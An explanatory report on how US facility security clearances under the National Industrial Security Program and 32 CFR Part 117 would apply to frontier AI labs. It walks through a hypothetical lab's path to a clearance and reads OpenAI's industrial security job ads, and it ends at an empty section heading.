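# Facility security clearances for AI developers under the US National Industrial Security Program

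## What a facility clearance is and who runs the program

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the United States government's program for protecting classified information held by private companies, universities and other organizations outside government. Before an agency can share classified information with a company, the government must find that the company is eligible to see such information up to a stated level. This finding is called a facility security clearance, or facility clearance (FCL). Despite the name, it belongs to a legal entity, not a building. A company that holds one is called a cleared contractor and must follow 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule that security staff still call the NISPOM, after the operating manual it grew out of.

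Weapons makers have worked under this arrangement for decades. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, operate differently. Many publish research, recruit from abroad and let employees read widely across the company's work. How much a clearance would change these practices depends first on what counts as classified and who decides.

### Levels and categories

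Most classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed on December 29, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's online text of Part 117, defines three levels of classified information by the damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. A clearance at one level also covers the levels below it.

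Some information carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Its legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the Secretary of Energy retains authority over access to it. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources, methods and analytical processes, and is handled only within access systems that the Director of National Intelligence sets up. A special access program (SAP) gives particularly sensitive information more protection than its level normally requires. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any of these categories, because under the eCFR text a separate granting authority decides on access to each.

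Agencies also restrict much unclassified material, known as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI has its own regulation, and compliance with it falls outside the NISP, although government reviewers may assess that compliance alongside classified work when a classified contract includes CUI. Information that a company keeps in its own systems is not CUI if it neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one. The weights of a model that a lab trained on its own account would ordinarily fall into this last group. A facility clearance does not turn those weights into government secrets, even though they may be the company's most valuable asset and an obvious target for spies.

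### The company, the person and the safe

A facility clearance makes a company eligible to receive classified information, but this alone does not give its employees access. Under the eCFR text, the company may give an employee access if the employee has a personnel clearance (PCL) at the right level, has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and has a valid need-to-know. A PCL is the government's finding that a person is eligible for access up to a stated level. An employee has a need-to-know when someone who already holds the information judges that the employee requires it for work essential to a classified contract or program.

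Suppose a lab holds a Secret facility clearance and employs a researcher who has a Top Secret personnel clearance from an earlier job. At the lab she can see Secret material but nothing higher, because an employee's access cannot exceed the company's clearance level. A colleague with the same clearance who does not work on the classified contract cannot see the material, because access also requires a need to know. An uncleared manager who supervises them both cannot see it either, however senior. This is a sharp change for a company used to open internal documents, but the need-to-know rule in Part 117 applies only to classified information, not to the lab's ordinary research.

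A contractor needs a further approval to keep classified material on its premises. The agency in charge must find that the contractor can safeguard the material, and there must be a legitimate government requirement for storing it there. Many cleared contractors never seek this approval. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress, describes "non-possessing" facilities, which hold no classified material and process none on their own computers. Their cleared staff do classified work at a government site or another contractor's. The website k4i's summary of the report puts the number of these facilities at roughly 5,000, about 40 percent of all cleared facilities. A lab could therefore hold a facility clearance without ever keeping classified material in its offices.

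If the lab wants to run a model on classified data in its own building, the computer system needs its own authorization. In March 2026 the program's advisory committee of government and industry members, NISPPAC (2026), heard that this step was taking 64 days on average, against a limit of 90. An industry member complained that the government was taking much longer, 12 to 18 months, to accredit physical facilities. A pilot program lets small contractors and universities avoid some of this process by doing Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own.

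### From Executive Order 10865 to Part 117

The worry that secrets can leak from a commercial firm as easily as from a government ministry is older than the program. A speaker at the same March 2026 meeting retold how Julius Rosenberg, an inspector, stole the proximity fuse from Emerson Radio, a company better known for its radios and Christmas lights (NISPPAC, 2026). The fuse was a wartime device that set off a shell near its target.

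President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10865, "Safeguarding Classified Information within Industry", in 1960. It is best known for requiring a formal process before the government could take away a contractor employee's clearance. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, an independent legal body, now runs that process. Its director told NISPPAC that these on-the-record protections had covered industry for 65 years, and that the Defense Department was still trying to extend them to soldiers and its own civilian staff.

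Agencies ran separate industrial security programs until January 1993, when Executive Order 12829 replaced them with a single one, the NISP. The order also required the Secretary of Defense to issue and maintain an operating manual. For years that manual was an internal Defense Department document, number 5220.22-M, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The department published it as a regulation, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), on December 21, 2020. The rule took effect on February 24, 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply. According to *DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the rule kept the manual's existing requirements and added two significant changes.

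The Defense Department amended Part 117 in August 2021, in the section that sets the compliance deadlines. As of July 17, 2026, the eCFR showed no 2025 or 2026 amendments to the sections on definitions, security officers, reporting, company clearances and classification. In May, an *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) from DCSA, the department's security agency, gave contractors new guidance on insider threats, but such letters only clarify existing duties and do not have the force of law. The same month, the department proposed that companies report foreign ownership on contracts above five million dollars, even where no classified information is involved. The proposal would work through defense procurement rules and would cover companies without a clearance (National Law Review, 2026).

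A larger revision may be coming. Industry members told NISPPAC in March 2026 that they were starting an AI-assisted review of the whole program, called "NISP 2.0", and would consider whether it needed a complete rewrite. They expected to have recommendations in about four months. At the same meeting, officials declined to comment on rumored changes to the executive order on controlled unclassified information. A member of the public asked what would happen if the government abolished the Confidential level, but got no substantive answer. The level still existed in August, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the program, listed all three classification levels in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

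### The five agencies and DCSA

The eCFR text of Part 117 gives five "cognizant security agencies" security authority over contractors: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are responsible for nuclear information, the Director of National Intelligence sets the terms for intelligence sources and methods, and Homeland Security runs a small program for sharing classified information with operators of critical infrastructure. The Defense Department handles most of the rest and also provides industrial security services to 35 other agencies by agreement.

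The Defense Department handles its part of the program through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which it formed in 2019 by merging three older organizations. DCSA decides whether a company is eligible, addresses foreign ownership, authorizes classified computer systems and inspects contractors' security programs. It also vets individuals, and makes 85 percent of all federal security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). GAO reports that the agency covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. A lab with a defense contract would deal with DCSA almost from the start. However, the Pentagon's leadership can exempt a special access program from DCSA's oversight, and a lab that needed Restricted Data would also have to meet the Energy Department's requirements.

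DCSA's published counts of cleared facilities differ slightly. Its web page, *National Industrial Security Program Oversight*, gives approximately 12,500, while a January 2025 fact sheet, DCSA (2025), gives about 13,000. The lower figure seems more reliable because GAO reports an exact count of 12,519 for fiscal year 2023. One company can have several facilities. David Cattler, a former DCSA director, spoke of more than 10,000 cleared companies with 13,000 facilities, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. Contractors had about 4,550 classified computer systems in March 2026, down from about 5,500 in late 2024, largely because officials had removed duplicate entries.

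None of these figures is a count of people. A question from the public in the NISPPAC minutes refers to "hundreds of thousands of cleared contractors", which gives a sense of the scale but is not an official statistic. The workforce that oversees them is small. GAO found that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security, spent $163.2 million on it, and carried out more than 4,600 security reviews.

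### Who may classify

Only a government official with written authority can decide for the first time that a piece of information needs protection. Part 117 calls this original classification. Nobody at a contractor can do this, whatever clearance they hold, so a lab's security officer cannot mark a research result Secret to keep it out of a journal.

Contractors routinely perform derivative classification, which means incorporating, paraphrasing or restating classified information, or putting it into a new form. Employees who do this must carry forward the information's existing markings. They take their guidance from a properly marked source document or a classification guide. For each classified contract, the contracting agency also uses a contract security classification specification (form DD 254) to identify the specific elements that need protection.

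Suppose a lab researcher writes a report on a model's hacking skills, based mostly on the lab's own unclassified tests, but two paragraphs draw on a Secret briefing. She marks the report Secret, names herself as the classifier, cites the briefing as her source and copies its declassification date. If she had used several classified sources, she would list them all and apply the longest period of protection among them. The eCFR text also directs her, whenever possible, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum so that the rest of the document stays unclassified. She needs training in these rules at least once every two years. She can challenge a marking she disagrees with, but the contracting agency makes the final decision on what its guidance means, and she must protect the information in the meantime.

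Classification thus extends from the government's information to whatever a lab writes using it. It is harder to say whether classification can also cover work a lab did without that information. The nuclear safety tests of Anthropic's model Claude raise this question.

### Why a frontier lab would want a clearance

In June 2026, President Trump issued a directive to speed up the adoption of AI in national security agencies. It also changed governance and oversight policy (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The directive calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). An executive order issued a few days earlier covered AI cybersecurity and the secure deployment of frontier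 models (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*).

The most obvious reason for an AI lab to get a facility clearance is to work on classified contracts. If a lab wants its engineers to adapt a model to classified data, or to fix it when it fails on a classified network, it needs people who are allowed to see what the model is doing there. The lab cannot apply for a clearance itself; a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A contractor may not use its clearance in advertising, so prestige is a poor reason to seek one.

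Threat briefings are another reason to seek a facility clearance. GAO reports that in 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information and technology from industry, and that software was among the three most targeted categories. A lab worried about theft of its weights would want to know what intelligence agencies know about the thieves. A facility clearance helps with this but isn't essential, because agencies can grant access to chosen individuals outside the NISP, and Homeland Security's program for critical infrastructure has its own eligibility process, which does not count as a facility clearance. An executive briefed in either of these ways still cannot repeat the briefing to uncleared colleagues, so the people who run the lab's defenses may learn only that they should change something.

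The case for clearance is strongest when a lab wants to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows the right answers, many of which are Restricted Data. Uncleared staff can write questions from the open literature and score the replies against it. But no official may tell them whether a reply contains a classified fact, so they cannot be sure whether the model is harmless or is producing answers they cannot check.

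## How a frontier lab would be cleared, step by step

A lab that wants to check its model's answers against classified facts needs some of its own people in the program, usually through a clearance for the company. This section follows an invented lab through that process. The lab is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It has 3,000 employees, and 60 of them would need access to classified information to adapt its model for a Defense Department network under a Secret contract. Its chief executive is a naturalized US citizen who also sits on the board. One of the seven directors is British. A foreign state's investment fund holds 8 percent of the shares and has no board seat.

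None of these facts rules the lab out. Each adds paperwork, though, and the fund could add months.

### Finding a sponsor

The lab first needs a contracting office or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. A sponsor can act at any stage of contracting when the lab needs access, including while bids are still open, according to eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*.

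If the sponsor makes the request before the contract award, it must send the solicitation number, the solicitation's opening and closing dates, the classification level and a pre-award DD 254, according to Department of Defense slides. After the award, it must send the DD 254, the statement of work and the contracting office's written authorization. The DD 254 matters most because it is the usual evidence that the company needs classified access. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer, advises choosing the facility security officer (FSO) before the sponsor submits the request, since the sponsor has to supply that person's contact details.

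New companies often get stuck at this step. For its study of the program, *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), the nonprofit research organization MITRE drew on interviews and questionnaires from 105 organizations. Companies of all sizes said that the government rarely provides a DD 254 before it awards a contract. A new company without the form struggles to show that it needs access, which makes it hard to get the clearance that would help it win a contract and receive the form. Some contracting officers had never sponsored a company, or preferred to leave sponsorship to a large contractor.

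Sponsorship by a cleared contractor is often quicker, according to the same interviewees, because industry knows the procedure better. But smaller firms told MITRE that they accepted lower margins as subcontractors and that the arrangement could expose their intellectual property to the sponsor. A frontier lab would probably have more bargaining power, since the customer wants its particular model. It would still have to decide how much a defense contractor may learn about that model.

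A request can also fail because the work does not require a clearance. Jones notes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, that DCSA stops processing a company whose contract requires only background checks or entry to a military base. If the example lab's engineers could do their part on unclassified data while cleared government staff ran the model, the lab might not need a clearance. DCSA removes a rejected sponsorship request from its queue, and the sponsor must submit a new one, according to DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023).

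### The eligibility tests

Once it has a sponsor, the lab must meet nine requirements in § 117.9(c) and keep meeting them for as long as it holds the clearance.

| Requirement | The example lab |
|---|---|
| A legitimate government need for the company to have access, consistent with national security | The Secret contract supplies the need |
| Organization under US, state, territorial or recognized tribal law | The Delaware charter is enough |
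| Location in the United States or its territories | US offices qualify; an overseas office would not |
| A record of integrity and lawful conduct in business | DCSA judges this; the section lists no disqualifying offenses |
| Three cleared officials, none of them barred from government contracts | The chief executive and one or two others must qualify |
| No foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) so great that clearance would harm the national interest | The lab must disclose the state fund |
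| Enough cleared employees to carry out the rule | The lab needs cleared security staff as well as engineers |
| No unacceptable risk to national security | DCSA judges this |
| Any further requirements in law or agency policy | Restricted Data, for example, would bring in the Energy Department |

The public benefit charter makes no difference, because the second requirement concerns the law under which a company exists, not its purpose. None of the nine requirements mentions a company's publications, its foreign employees or the protection of its model weights. The eighth is broad enough for DCSA to consider these if it saw a danger in them, but the lab does not have to change its general publishing or hiring policy to apply.

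### The package and its deadlines

The schedule starts when DCSA accepts the sponsorship. According to DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025), the company studies the guidance between Day 5 and Day 10 and uploads its documents to the agency's online system between Day 10 and Day 20. DCSA then checks the package for completeness and risk. By Day 45 the company must submit investigation requests for the managers who need clearances. Jones adds that their fingerprints are due the same day and that weekends and holidays count.

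The two most legally important forms are Standard Form 328 (SF 328) and DD Form 441. On SF 328, the lab discloses its foreign owners, contracts and other foreign ties. DD Form 441 is the Defense Department's security agreement, and the *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2015), published by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS), lists it among the forms every company must sign. The lab also uploads its bylaws, its ownership records, written appointments of its security officials and a list of its key management personnel, the people who can influence the company or its classified work.

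SF 328 could take a frontier lab longer than the rest of the package. At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, an industry member complained that one question on the updated form covers any agreement with a foreign person, and that answering it takes months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals. The example lab sells access to its model around the world and would have to gather those agreements by the Day 20 deadline, so it would be wise to start well before it has a sponsor.

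DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to a December 2025 DCSA newsletter that Jones quotes. A common mistake is to send a chart of managers when DCSA wants a chart of owners that runs up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. Other companies send a list of key managers that contradicts their bylaws. An incomplete company package sets a company back less than a rejected sponsorship does. Under the 2023 procedures, DCSA discontinues the process, but the company can start again with the same sponsor.

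Companies and officials disagree about the cause. Government interviewees told MITRE that more than half of first submissions contained errors or gaps. Companies did not dispute this, but they complained that DCSA raised a new error each time they fixed the last one. Both accounts can be true. MITRE's study set out to collect industry's view, so it is better evidence of what applicants experience than of how well DCSA performs. In March 2026 DCSA was drafting a new handbook that it hoped would reduce rejections.

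### Directors who stay outside

The list of key management personnel includes the three officials every cleared company must have: a senior management official (SMO), an FSO and an insider threat program senior official (ITPSO). According to eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, it also includes anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. All seven directors of the example lab would probably belong on it, since a board normally chooses the chief executive and approves the budget.

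Not everyone on the list needs a clearance. For everyone except the three officials, DCSA either requires a clearance or allows the company to formally exclude the person from access to classified information. The company can propose an exclusion, but DCSA decides.

The British director is an obvious candidate for exclusion, because a non-citizen can receive only a limited form of access. To exclude the director, the lab's board passes a resolution using the rule's wording. The resolution affirms that the named director will not require or have classified information, and "can be effectively and formally excluded from" all such information that the government discloses to the company. It must also affirm that the director does not hold a position that would "enable them to adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in performing classified contracts.

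The part about influence is harder to affirm than the part about access, because any company can keep papers away from one person, but a director votes on strategy and spending, which can both affect a contract. The example lab's board can still make the statement honestly, because the British director has one vote in seven and cannot change a policy alone. It would be harder if the director chaired the board or led a committee that could stop the lab from releasing a model to military customers. DCSA might then not accept the exclusion until the lab changed the director's role.

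As worded, the resolution does not limit the director's other rights. The director can still vote, read the lab's unclassified research, question its safety policy and argue against taking defense work.

The lab could also ask to exclude the five remaining American directors, which would avoid five investigations and leave the chief executive as the only board member with access. But this would weaken the board, because if the model behaved badly on the classified network, the directors would have to rely on an unclassified account from the executive they are supposed to supervise. A company with a public purpose in its charter has good reason to get at least one or two independent directors cleared, even if DCSA does not require it.

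### The state fund

DCSA treats a company as under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. A foreign government need only be able to use that power, even if it isn't doing so. A board resolution, the lightest remedy in the eCFR text of § 117.11, may be enough for the fund's 8 percent stake. It suits a foreign shareholder that has neither the votes to elect a director nor any other right to a board seat. The lab's board would identify the fund, describe its shares, acknowledge the company's security obligations, and certify that the fund does not need classified information, will not have it and can be kept from it. The board would renew that assurance to DCSA every year and give copies of the resolution to the lab's directors and key managers.

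DCSA considers all the foreign ties together, including ownership by a foreign government and that country's record of spying on the United States, so the small size of the holding does not decide the outcome. A large loan or data center contract from the same state could count for more than the shares. If the fund gained the right to a board seat while Americans kept control, the likely remedy would be a security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen from outside the company on the board. If a foreign owner had control, the agreement would be stricter. The lab cannot see classified information until DCSA is satisfied with the remedy. Companies told MITRE that review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more, but that figure includes cases where the foreign owner has far more power than this fund.

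### Clearing the three officials

The SMO has to be an employee with ultimate authority over the facility's operations, which at the example lab is the chief executive. DCSA can excuse a director from vetting at this stage, but not the SMO. If the chief executive refused or failed the investigation, the application would stop. The rule normally requires the officials to be US citizens and treats naturalized citizens the same as citizens by birth, though the vetting will cover ties abroad.

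The chief executive appoints the other two officials in writing. The FSO supervises the protection of classified information and the ITPSO runs the insider threat program. One employee may hold both posts. Jones points out that a manager who has been without a clearance for more than 24 months has to start again with a new questionnaire, so the lab would save time by hiring a currently cleared employee away from a defense contractor.

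An individual Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, according to the most recent DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs. The investigation takes 97 of those days, and adjudication, the decision on its results, takes 126. For a Secret clearance, the investigation averages 59 days and adjudication 117. These averages cover all cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives earlier industry figures of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but those cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so comparing the two sets would exaggerate any slowdown.

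Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. In March 2026, a DCSA official told NISPPAC that the agency had worked through its investigation backlog so quickly that 12,000 finished cases were waiting for a decision.

For the example lab, the two Secret stages add up to 176 days. If it submitted its requests on Day 45, it could expect decisions around Day 220, a little over seven months after DCSA accepted the sponsorship. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on averages, and the lab must wait for the official whose clearance takes longest.

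DCSA's decision on the company does not depend on clearing the 60 engineers. If some of them must see classified material to prepare a bid or negotiate the contract, DCSA can process their clearances at the same time as the company's. An engineer gets no access until both the company's clearance and their own are in place. The lab's other employees, more than 2,900 people, need no government vetting unless they take on a security post or another role that requires access.

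### From an interim clearance to a final one

Under eCFR § 117.9, DCSA has full discretion to grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue. In practice, Jones writes, DCSA's 2021 handbook requires that the company have no unresolved foreign ownership, that its key managers hold at least interim clearances, and that it have completed an orientation. The example lab would therefore need its board resolution on the state fund in place before it could receive an interim clearance.

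An interim clearance lets work begin, with some limits on what employees may see, but DCSA withdraws it if the company cannot or will not finish the process. If a key manager loses an interim clearance, the company must remove that manager from the post or lose its own interim status. That choice would be hard for a lab whose chief executive is also its founder.

The final clearance lasts until the company gives it up or the government ends it. DCSA publishes no average for how long it takes to get one and, as Jones quotes it, "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." The available numbers give only a rough idea. DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 two counts earlier. One large contractor, which already knew the procedure, told MITRE that clearing an additional site took just over seven months on average, with a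 range of one to 17 months.

Seven or eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for the example lab if its paperwork passes the first time, and a year or more is quite possible if it does not. A lapse in government funding could lengthen either timeline. DCSA's *NISP Notification*, issued for a shutdown, deferred new facility clearances until funding returned, except for contracts that supported activities exempt from the shutdown.

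### Permission to keep secrets in the building

If the 60 engineers do all their classified work at a military site, the lab does not need the separate approval for storage. To do the work at its own facility, it would need approval for its computers as well as for storage. A cluster of servers running a model on secret data is too big to lock in a cabinet, so it would probably need what Part 117 calls a closed area, a space with its own protection for material whose size or nature makes ordinary storage impractical. The lab would also appoint a cleared and technically competent information system security manager. MITRE recommends that every newly cleared company include one among its key management personnel, because none of the three officials now required has to know anything about cybersecurity.

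Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas, where classified material can stay out of locked containers, if they follow DCSA's procedures (NISPPAC). Companies told MITRE that some DCSA regions accept the paperwork for a computer system while the room is still under review, but others want the room finished first.

A lab should also expect to explain its technology. One space company in the study said it was told to build two launchpads, one for commercial payloads and one for the government's, and replied that it would never build two identical pads for the same rocket. A reviewer who did not know how AI developers share computing power between projects could make a similarly expensive request.

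### Clearing a subsidiary instead

The lab could instead put its classified work into a new subsidiary and seek a clearance for that company. DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If the parent doesn't need one, the subsidiary can exclude it with the same kind of resolution that excluded the British director, since the official wording allows either a company or a person to be named.

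Suppose the example lab forms a subsidiary, moves the 60 engineers into it and hires a president with a current Secret clearance to run it. The president becomes the SMO, so the lab's chief executive no longer has to fill that role. The British director stays on the parent's board and has no seat on the subsidiary's. Security reviews also become narrower. A DCSA review can extend to a cleared contractor's employees and all the areas under its control, which could mean 3,000 people and every office at the undivided lab but only the subsidiary's own staff and premises after the split.

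DCSA still reviews the parent. DCSA (2024) tells parent companies to submit their governance documents, ownership records and a list of their key managers with citizenship, along with exclusion resolutions and a consolidated SF 328 for the corporate family. The state fund remains an issue because its 8 percent stake in the parent makes it an indirect owner of the subsidiary, and DCSA looks at foreign interests in the immediate, intermediate and ultimate parents.

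The subsidiary also has to sign the Defense Department contract itself or work under another cleared company. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if it does none of the classified work. If the parent signed the contract and passed the classified work to the subsidiary, the parent would need a clearance after all.

The subsidiary's board would have more trouble with the exclusion resolution's statement about influence, which affirms that the parent is in no position to harm the performance of classified contracts. The parent owns the subsidiary, can replace its directors and supplies the model. It could withdraw a version the military depends on or change the uses it permits. A license giving the subsidiary a fixed copy of the model and the right to keep using it would make the statement more believable. But the parent would then give up some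 control over how the military uses its technology, which a lab with strict usage policies might find harder to accept than a background check on its chief executive.

Engineers in the subsidiary would learn how the model fails on classified tasks but could describe those failures to the people who train it only in unclassified terms. The need-to-know rule creates the same barrier inside a single company, but there the lab can get clearances for a few of its model trainers and assign them to the contract without changing their employer. A subsidiary makes sense if the classified work is steady and mostly consists of adapting finished models. Clearing the whole company is probably simpler if the best researchers need to move between classified and unclassified projects.

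### Access without a full clearance

Some labs need only a limited clearance, which an agency can request under § 117.9(m) when it has one narrow job in mind. Only a government contracting office can sponsor one, and it must describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. The clearance covers only that agency's information for that contract and ends when the need for it ends. DCSA will confirm the clearance only to that agency.

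A limited clearance would save the example lab little work now and would restrict what it could do later. Apart from the limits that the agency has asked for, the company must still meet the ordinary requirements, which include having cleared officials and resolving any concerns about foreign ownership. A separate limited clearance exists for companies that have not resolved those concerns, but only in exceptional circumstances.

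A lab that mainly wants warnings about hackers could seek them through the Department of Homeland Security's classified critical infrastructure protection program (§ 117.22). The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which people and organizations may receive classified information through the program. If the lab later wanted the Secret contract, it would still need a sponsor and a facility clearance.

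The eCFR text of § 117.2(b)(1) preserves agencies' power to give individuals access to classified information outside the program. An agency could also take on one of the lab's researchers as a consultant if it wanted their advice, and do the vetting itself.

The Defense Department has a formal version of this, the Enhanced Security Program, which lets officials hold classified conversations with experts and executives from companies that have no facility clearance. The program covers information only up to Secret, and companies that already have a clearance or are applying for one are not eligible. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. After learning about it, they liked the idea but saw little use for it, because most of the work it would support is Top Secret. The study recommends raising the classification limit and letting a few people from an uncleared company read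 classified solicitations, which would help with the sponsorship problem.

The example lab's leaders might benefit from a Secret-level conversation before they commit to anything larger. A few of them could hear what the Defense Department wants from the model and decide whether to pursue the contract.

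## OpenAI's security team and the officers the rule requires

Outsiders cannot easily learn whether a frontier lab is a cleared contractor. Section 117.9(a)(9) of the eCFR text bars contractors from using a clearance "for advertising or promotional purposes", so a lab is unlikely to announce one in a press release. But the same paragraph lets contractors advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, and OpenAI has publicly described the security staff it wants for classified work since at least August 2025. Its job ads are the main public evidence of what an industrial security team at a frontier lab does.

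### What the job ads prove

The earliest ad, OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025), offered $247,500 to $325,000 a year plus equity to someone who would build a program across San Francisco, Washington and New York. The work included building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms for handling SCI. In 2026 the company looked for more specialized staff. *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* was for an officer to help run secure facilities and get them through inspections. *Personnel Security Specialist* described a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance checks, access requests and briefings. *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* was for someone to lead security for the company's compartmented and special access work.

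Read in date order, the ads suggest that OpenAI went from planning a classified program to running one in a little over a year. They are weak evidence on timing, because an employer can hire for work it has not yet won. OpenAI does not state in any of them that it holds a facility clearance, and it names no SMO, FSO or ITPSO. The best evidence of a clearance is that the personnel specialist must keep records in NISS, DCSA's database for company clearances. A company would have little need to do that unless it had a clearance or was applying for one, though that company could be a subsidiary of OpenAI.

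Most of the duties in the ads correspond to something Part 117 already requires.

| Duty in OpenAI's ads | Matching part of the rule |
|---|---|
| Track who has a clearance and what they may access | § 117.10: keep employees' records accurate in the government's system |
| Brief and debrief cleared staff | § 117.12: before first access, every year, and when access ends |
| Guide staff through "reportable events" | § 117.8: reports on cleared employees and on the company |
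| Support self-inspections | § 117.7(h): at least one a year, with a written report |
| Lead federal inspections | § 117.7(h): a company must take part to keep its clearance |
| Run an insider threat program | § 117.7(d) |
| Build and accredit SCIFs | § 117.23, through the terms of each contract |

In the 2025 ad and the first CSSO/CPSO ad, OpenAI also gives the team a part in safeguarding "sensitive R&D initiatives," but Part 117 covers research only where it involves classified information. If the same people protect classified information and ordinary research, a lab may end up applying the habits of classified work to that research, though this would be the lab's decision, not DCSA's.

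### The four security posts

Every cleared company needs a senior management official (SMO) at the top, a facility security officer (FSO) for security and an insider threat program senior official (ITPSO) for insider threats. Under 32 CFR § 117.7(b), the SMO must appoint the other two, make sure the company has a working system of security controls, stay "fully informed" of classified operations, and make decisions based on classified threat reports.

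A company needs the fourth officer, an information system security manager (ISSM), only if it processes classified information on a computer system at its own facility. The ISSM writes the system's security documents, trains its users, checks it at least once a year, and certifies to DCSA in writing that its controls are in place and tested. The ISSM also works with the ITPSO, because a person who steals files usually leaves traces on a computer. OpenAI's ads mention colleagues in classified IT and information systems security, but none of the four ads is for an ISSM.

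OpenAI's head of industrial security looks most like a facility security officer (FSO). Under the 2025 job ad, that person is the main contact for government security officials and leads inspections and incident investigations. However, OpenAI asks only for experience as an FSO or in a similar post and does not offer the title, so the FSO could be the head or someone who reports to the head.

The senior management official (SMO), facility security officer (FSO), insider threat program senior official (ITPSO) and information system security manager (ISSM) must usually be US citizens. The SMO, FSO and ITPSO need a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's, so a company with a Top Secret clearance cannot have an FSO with only a Secret one. The ISSM needs a clearance that matches the most sensitive information on the systems they manage, which may be lower than the company's.

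One employee may hold more than one of these posts, depending on the size and complexity of the company's security operations. The founder of a ten-person start-up could be SMO, FSO and ITPSO, but a lab with secure rooms in several cities would struggle to justify giving one person all three posts. If the ITPSO and FSO are different people, the ITPSO must make the FSO an integral part of the insider threat program. Related companies can share one ITPSO, but each cleared company must appoint that person separately, and the ITPSO must give DCSA a plan for running the program across the group.

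Under the rule, a lab that replaced its chief executive could temporarily exclude the new one from classified information while the government completed the vetting, as long as another cleared employee could carry out the SMO's duties. Section 117.9(g) of the eCFR text does not allow this for an FSO or ITPSO. A cleared employee must always fill those two posts, so a lab whose only cleared security officer resigned would need a cleared replacement at once. This may help explain why OpenAI asks for people who already have a clearance instead of hiring first and waiting months for the vetting.

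### Training

An FSO must finish the required training within six months of appointment. If the company is approved to store classified material, DCSA can require a further course on managing the program, also within six months. DCSA gives the FSO an initial security briefing, and the company then briefs everyone else.

An engineer who joins a classified contract gets a first briefing before seeing any classified information. Under § 117.12 of the eCFR text, the briefing covers how foreign intelligence services recruit insiders, how classification works, what the engineer must report, and the penalties for unauthorized disclosure. The engineer takes refresher training every 12 months, including a session on recognizing insider threats, and is debriefed when they leave the company or no longer need access. Security officers take this training too, as well as the courses for their own posts.

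None of this applies to employees without clearances. At a lab where only a few dozen people do classified work, the other employees may never learn how a foreign intelligence service might approach them unless the lab decides to brief its whole staff.

### Whether the chief executive is accountable

The SMO can leave the daily work to the FSO but must "retain accountability" for the management and operations of the facility, and may not pass that accountability to a subordinate. In a company that holds the clearance itself, the SMO would almost certainly be the chief executive, since the eCFR definition makes the SMO responsible for the company's policy and strategy. A chief security officer does not fit because the chief executive can overrule them. A president or chief operating officer might qualify if the board gave them the final say over operations, but few founders of AI labs would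 accept this.

The definition expressly includes companies whose employees see classified information only at government sites or at another contractor's site.

Every year the chief executive, as SMO, would have to certify in writing to DCSA that the company has inspected itself, briefed its other key managers on the results and taken appropriate corrective action, and that management fully supports the security program. Signing this without reading the inspection report would be risky, but section 117.7 sets no test for being "fully informed" and no personal fine for an SMO who is not. The main sanction is that the company can lose its clearance. In practice, the duty to be fully informed makes it hard for a chief executive to blame the FSO for a failure that the FSO had reported.

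### Officers for compartmented and special access programs

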